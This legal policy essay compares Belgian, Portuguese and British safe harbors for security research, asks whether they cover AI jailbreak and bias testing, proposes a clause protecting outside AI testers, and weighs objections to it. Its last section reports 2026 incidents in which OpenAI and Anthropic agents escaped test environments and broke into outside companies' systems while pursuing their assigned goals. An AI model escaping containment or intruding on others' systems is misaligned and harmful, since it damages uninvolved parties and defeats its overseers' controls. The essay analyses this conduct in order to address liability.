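Belgium and Portugal let people look for security flaws in a computer system without its owner's permission. Both countries put this protection into their criminal law, so it is firmer than a prosecutor's policy or a company's promise. But it covers only the search for security flaws, which leaves out much of what AI researchers test for.

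### Belgium

Until 2023, a Belgian who broke into a system to warn its owner about a flaw committed a crime, even if the owner welcomed the warning. Intigriti's *New Belgian legal framework gives safe harbor to ethical hackers* reports that a 2022 act on whistleblowers introduced a safe harbor, which took effect in February 2023. DLA Piper's *Ethical hacking is now allowed under Belgian law* (2023) explains that it protects any person or company, including the target's own employees. A 2024 cybersecurity law contains the current version.

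The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the national cybersecurity agency, sets out the conditions in *Vulnerability reporting to the CCB*. Researchers may do only what is necessary and proportionate to confirm a flaw and report it, and they must not intend fraud or harm. They must send a short notice to the responsible organization and the Centre within 24 hours of discovering a potential vulnerability. A full description, with steps to reproduce the flaw, is due within 72 hours. Researchers need a written agreement before they start work on a few sensitive bodies, such as the police, the intelligence services and the courts.

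In return, the law can excuse a long list of offences, including unauthorized access, copying data, possessing hacking tools and intercepting communications.

The protection has two large gaps. First, it mainly protects against prosecution, and Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2025* (2025) describes it as protection from criminal liability. A researcher sued for breach of contract could argue that a company should not recover damages for conduct the law excuses, but the Centre doesn't promise that result in its guidance. The protection also doesn't give anyone a right to keep an account. Second, if any part of the tested system is outside Belgium, the researcher is protected only under Belgian law. Somebody in Ghent who tests an American company's chatbot could therefore have a good defense in Belgium but none in California.

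Researchers also may not disclose a vulnerability without the Centre's agreement. The Centre considers the organization's position, and its guidance sets no deadline for it to agree. The rules are still an improvement for researchers whose work used to be a crime, but those whose work was never a crime, such as testers with valid accounts, would do better not to rely on them.

### Portugal

Portuguese law started from a similar baseline. ECIJA's *Ethical Hackers and Cybercrime* notes that any unauthorized access could in principle be a crime under the 2009 cybercrime law. A decree published in December 2025 added an exception, Article 8-A, which took effect on April 3, 2026, according to Garrigues' *New legal framework for cybersecurity*. In September the public prosecution service told prosecutors how to interpret it. Pinto (2026) reports in *Portugal clarifica quando os hackers não cometem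 crime* that a researcher must meet every condition and that claiming to be an ethical hacker is not enough.

| | Belgium | Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Offences excused | Unauthorized access, interception, copying data, possessing hacking tools and several others | Unauthorized access and interception |
| Time to report | 24 hours for a first notice, 72 hours for a full one | Immediately |
| Rewards | Only if agreed beforehand | No protection for uninvited testers who seek a reward |
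| Publication | With the Centre's agreement | After a set or agreed period |
| Data collected | Delete within a reasonable time after the report | Delete within 10 days of the repair |

Both laws rule out some methods, such as phishing and installing malware. In *A Safer Future for Security Research*, Woolslayer (2025) welcomed Portugal's exception as a foundation for a safe harbor but said researchers would need clear guidance.

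Portugal withdraws protection if a researcher's actions harm the organization or anyone else. Read literally, this rule would deny protection to a careful researcher who caused harm by accident. The U.S. Justice Department's 2022 policy for prosecutors is more forgiving because it requires only that researchers design their work to avoid harm.

Article 8-A also adds a burden for people who did not need its protection. Testers hired by the owner have permission and so generally commit neither offence. But according to Pinto, they must now report any vulnerabilities they find to the national cybersecurity center. This duty may be good for public security, since a client might prefer to keep a flaw quiet, but the testers get no new protection in exchange.

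### The British defense that has not arrived

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access a crime whatever the motive. In December 2004, Daniel Cuthbert donated to a website collecting for tsunami victims. When no confirmation appeared, he ran two tests to see whether the site was a scam and set off its intrusion alarm. The judge found the case proved "with some considerable regret", according to Briefly's *UK finally vows to look at 35-year-old Computer Misuse Act*.

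In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, the security minister, promised a defense for researchers who "meet certain safeguards", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers*. Members of Parliament then tried to hold the government to that promise. One proposal, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026), would have required ministers to review the need for a defense within a year. Its supporters withdrew it in February 2026 after ministers gave assurances, as CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News* reports. In May the government promised to reform the Computer Misuse Act through a National Security Bill. CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King's Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act* said the test was whether the bill would contain "a clear, workable statutory defence". Parliament does not appear to have enacted such a defense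 since.

Even a well-written defense would have limits. Woolslayer describes the British plan as a justification that researchers could raise even though they had committed every element of the offence. Police could therefore still arrest a researcher and seize their computers before anyone considered the defense.

### Whether these laws cover AI tests

Belgian law defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw "that can be exploited by a cyber threat". A chatbot that reveals one customer's messages to another clearly has one. A jailbreak that produces weapons advice is less clear, but a researcher could reasonably argue that it also qualifies. EU law defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include events that could harm a system's users or other people, and a criminal could use the jailbreak to cause such harm.

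Bias is the hardest flaw to cover, because a hiring tool that marks down older applicants harms them without anybody exploiting anything. The procedure also suits bias poorly, since researchers must stop once they have demonstrated a flaw on a small scale, but they may need thousands of answers to show that a model is biased. It is also unclear when the 24 hours would begin, because a statistical pattern has no obvious moment of discovery.

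The tester who opened a second account to look for leaked personal data would have a better chance of protection in Belgium than in Portugal. A leak is a security flaw, and Belgian law can excuse copying data if the tester keeps no more than is needed to prove the flaw. Portuguese law doesn't protect unauthorized copying or any breach of data protection law, so the tester might lose protection by recording the evidence. In both countries the company might also argue that giving a false name was social engineering, which neither law excuses. The tester could reply that the sign-up form was automated, so no person was deceived.

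### The Federation of American Scientists' proposal

In a June 2024 memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, Klyman and colleagues asked the U.S. Congress to add generative AI to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill that has not become law. The bill's safe harbor would protect research on social media platforms. They warned that it probably leaves out services such as OpenAI's.

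Social media law is a sensible place to start, because researchers who study those platforms also rely on accounts that a company can close. But the memo does not propose wording for the AI safe harbor, so it leaves open who would qualify and which legal claims would be barred. According to the memo, its sponsors wanted a statute because several companies had indicated that they would not change their practices until the government made them.

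The memo includes draft text only for its other main idea, which was to expand a Defense Department program that pays people for finding security flaws in AI models. The program would also cover "unsafe model behaviors". Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the House's defense bill for 2027 would create a related program, a department-wide system for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, with protection for whistleblowers. A reporting program gives researchers somewhere to send a finding, but it does not stop a company from suing them over how they got it.

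### A clause for outside testers

A legislature that wanted to protect outside testers could start from a clause like this:

1. Anyone may test an AI system that its developer offers to the public, to find out whether the system is insecure, unfair, unreliable or dangerous. The tester must use only the kind of access that the public can get, take reasonable care not to harm anyone or overload the service, and keep no more personal data than the test requires.
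2. A tester who finds a flaw that could help somebody cause serious injury must tell the developer promptly, and must wait 30 days before publishing the details needed to exploit it.
3. A tester who meets these conditions commits no computer crime or fraud by testing. The developer may not sue over the test, whether for breach of contract, unauthorized access or circumvention, or close an account because of it. If the developer does close one, the tester may open another under any name.
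4. A tester who is sued may ask the judge to apply this clause before the exchange of evidence begins. The judge must dismiss the suit unless the developer offers specific evidence that the tester broke a condition. A developer that loses at this stage pays the tester's legal costs.
5. Other people whom a test harms keep all their claims. This clause does not permit anyone to create or possess child sexual abuse material.
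6. Testers keep every other right, exemption and defense. Nothing in this clause implies that any other testing is unlawful.

The first paragraph protects testers based on what they do, whereas New York's exemption depends on where they work. The paragraph also omits the "sole" purpose and "security" purpose requirements found in other laws, so a tester may study bias and have mixed motives, as long as one aim is to learn about the system's faults.

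The second paragraph requires notice only for findings that could get people hurt. A broader duty would give companies early warning of every embarrassing result. A letter from the recording industry delayed Felten's team by about four months, and a company that knew a bias study was coming could try to delay it the same way.

The third paragraph deals with the claims that most safe harbors do not block. Portugal's law excuses two crimes, and the Justice Department's policy stops one kind of prosecution, but a company can still sue for breach of contract, the easiest claim to prove. Company promises, by contrast, bind only the company that makes them, as Woolslayer points out. In the United States, Congress would have to pass this paragraph, because a state can change its own contract and criminal law but can't remove liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or section 1201.

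Without the fourth paragraph, a tester with a valid defense could still run out of money fighting a lawsuit. California already has a similar procedure for suits that target people for speaking on public issues. It normally pauses the exchange of evidence while the judge considers an early motion to strike the claim, and a defendant who wins the motion can recover legal fees. Such a procedure would not end every case against a tester, because a judge may need to hear evidence to decide whether the tester took reasonable care. The safe harbor's conditions therefore need to be as concrete as possible.

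The last paragraph of the clause above copies the kind of savings clause that protected the libraries in *HathiTrust*. Unlike section 1201, the clause above creates no new claim against testers, so preserving their existing defenses is enough to leave them no worse off. The last paragraph's final sentence also addresses the Register of Copyrights' worry that an exemption would make other testing look illegal.

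### Four objections

The most common objection is that criminals will pretend to be researchers. Joana Bernardo of the law firm VdA warned that Portugal's change could encourage unauthorized intrusions and make it harder to hold anyone responsible for damage. Her concern is strongest if the law considers only the intruder's intent. Reporting duties help because a thief who plans to sell stolen data has little reason to describe the break-in to the victim within a day. The Belgian agency also advises researchers to keep logs and to report before the organization reacts or the police begin to investigate, which makes it easy to doubt someone who first claims to be a researcher after being arrested. Some criminals will still try it, but the clause above would not protect them if they had entered anyone else's account or stolen anything.

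Companies also object to losing control over risky tests. This objection is strong for a hospital network, where a clumsy intruder could interrupt treatment, and Belgium's written agreements for sensitive bodies reflect the view that some owners should have a veto. It is weaker for a chatbot that millions of strangers can already question. The company would keep its filters and rate limits and would not have to open its internal systems. The Register of Copyrights' concern about the cost of heavy testing is fair, so the clause does not protect people who overload the service.

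The danger of publishing flaws is harder to dismiss. Klyman and colleagues reply that foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway, and that secrecy has long been discredited as a way to keep systems secure. Capable governments may well find them, but a published method could also reach people who would never have found it themselves. An AI company may not be able to repair a model as quickly as an ordinary program, and nobody can recall an open-weight model. A delay therefore makes sense for instructions that could help somebody build a weapon, though 30 days will sometimes be too short. There is no reason to delay a finding that a hiring tool discriminates, because publishing it helps applicants and doesn't help attackers. An agency with an open-ended veto, as in Belgium, could block publication of both.

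Finally, sceptics say that researchers don't need immunity because the law rarely punishes them. The record partly supports this. Cuthbert's case is more than 20 years old, and in 2024 the Register found no example of an AI company threatening a researcher under section 1201. Most of the opposing evidence measures how much researchers worry about the law. Computer Weekly lists a 2020 survey in which 80% of British security professionals worried about prosecution for doing their jobs. Evidence submitted to UK Parliament cites a 2023 survey in which 71% of threat intelligence researchers worried about breaking the Computer Misuse Act by accident. Campaigners for reform ran the 2020 survey, and people who worry about a law are more likely to answer questions about it.

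Fear can still change what people study, and a law that deters research will produce few prosecutions. But the surveys can't show how much research the law prevented. The evidence is better for account bans, since four AI companies suspended accounts that people used for public interest research. Legislators who could pass only one part of the clause might therefore do more good by protecting accounts than by granting immunity from prosecution. Because prosecutions are rare, immunity would take very few cases away from prosecutors, which weakens the argument against immunity too.

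### When a test harms somebody else

In the summer of 2026, AI companies' own tests harmed outsiders. Lau and colleagues report that during an evaluation, an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a client of the technology company Modal. The agent used two OpenAI models, one of them an internal prototype. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later and said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the evaluation.

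On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three companies during tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Techdirt's *cfaa*, a collection of posts on the federal hacking law, argues that the agents in both cases had not really gone rogue, because they were using any means necessary to pursue the goals they had been given.

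Both companies had an honest reason to test, which was to learn what their models could do. It is less clear whether anyone broke the hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Techdirt applies the Ninth Circuit's August ruling on Amazon and Perplexity to these incidents. If a person and not the agent does the "accessing", somebody has to work out which person. The Act also requires intentional access, and OpenAI could say that nobody there meant to enter Hugging Face's systems. A victim might do better to sue for negligence, arguing that a company should foresee a break-in when it gives a capable agent a goal and leaves the safeguards off.

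There is a serious case for leniency, because a company may need to switch off a model's safeguards to learn how dangerous the model is without them. If every accident led to ruinous damages, companies might run easier tests or none, and discover the danger after release. But Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the experiment and still had to deal with the intrusion. OpenAI chose the test, built the environment and stood to benefit from the results, so it was in a much better position to prevent the harm or pay for it.

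A tester's honest purpose is a good reason not to imprison them, but a poor reason to make victims bear the losses from the testing. Ordinary negligence law already protects testers who take reasonable care, even if they cause harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly recommends safe harbors that avoid "a liability gap" and depend on auditors following established best practices.

The same rule should apply to outsiders. If a student's testing agent enters a hospital's network by accident, the hospital's loss is just as real as if OpenAI had caused it. The fifth paragraph of the clause would let the hospital sue, even though the student probably couldn't pay. Universities could deal with that by insuring such work and checking how researchers isolate their agents. Developers are in a different position from the hospital because they offer their systems to the public and can learn from the results.

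Klyman and colleagues wrote in 2024 that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks". That was reasonable when testing meant typing questions into a chatbot, but it is no longer true of tests in which agents can act on other people's computers. A law that excused all "good-faith AI safety testing" would protect the student with a second account, but it could also give OpenAI a defense against claims by Hugging Face.
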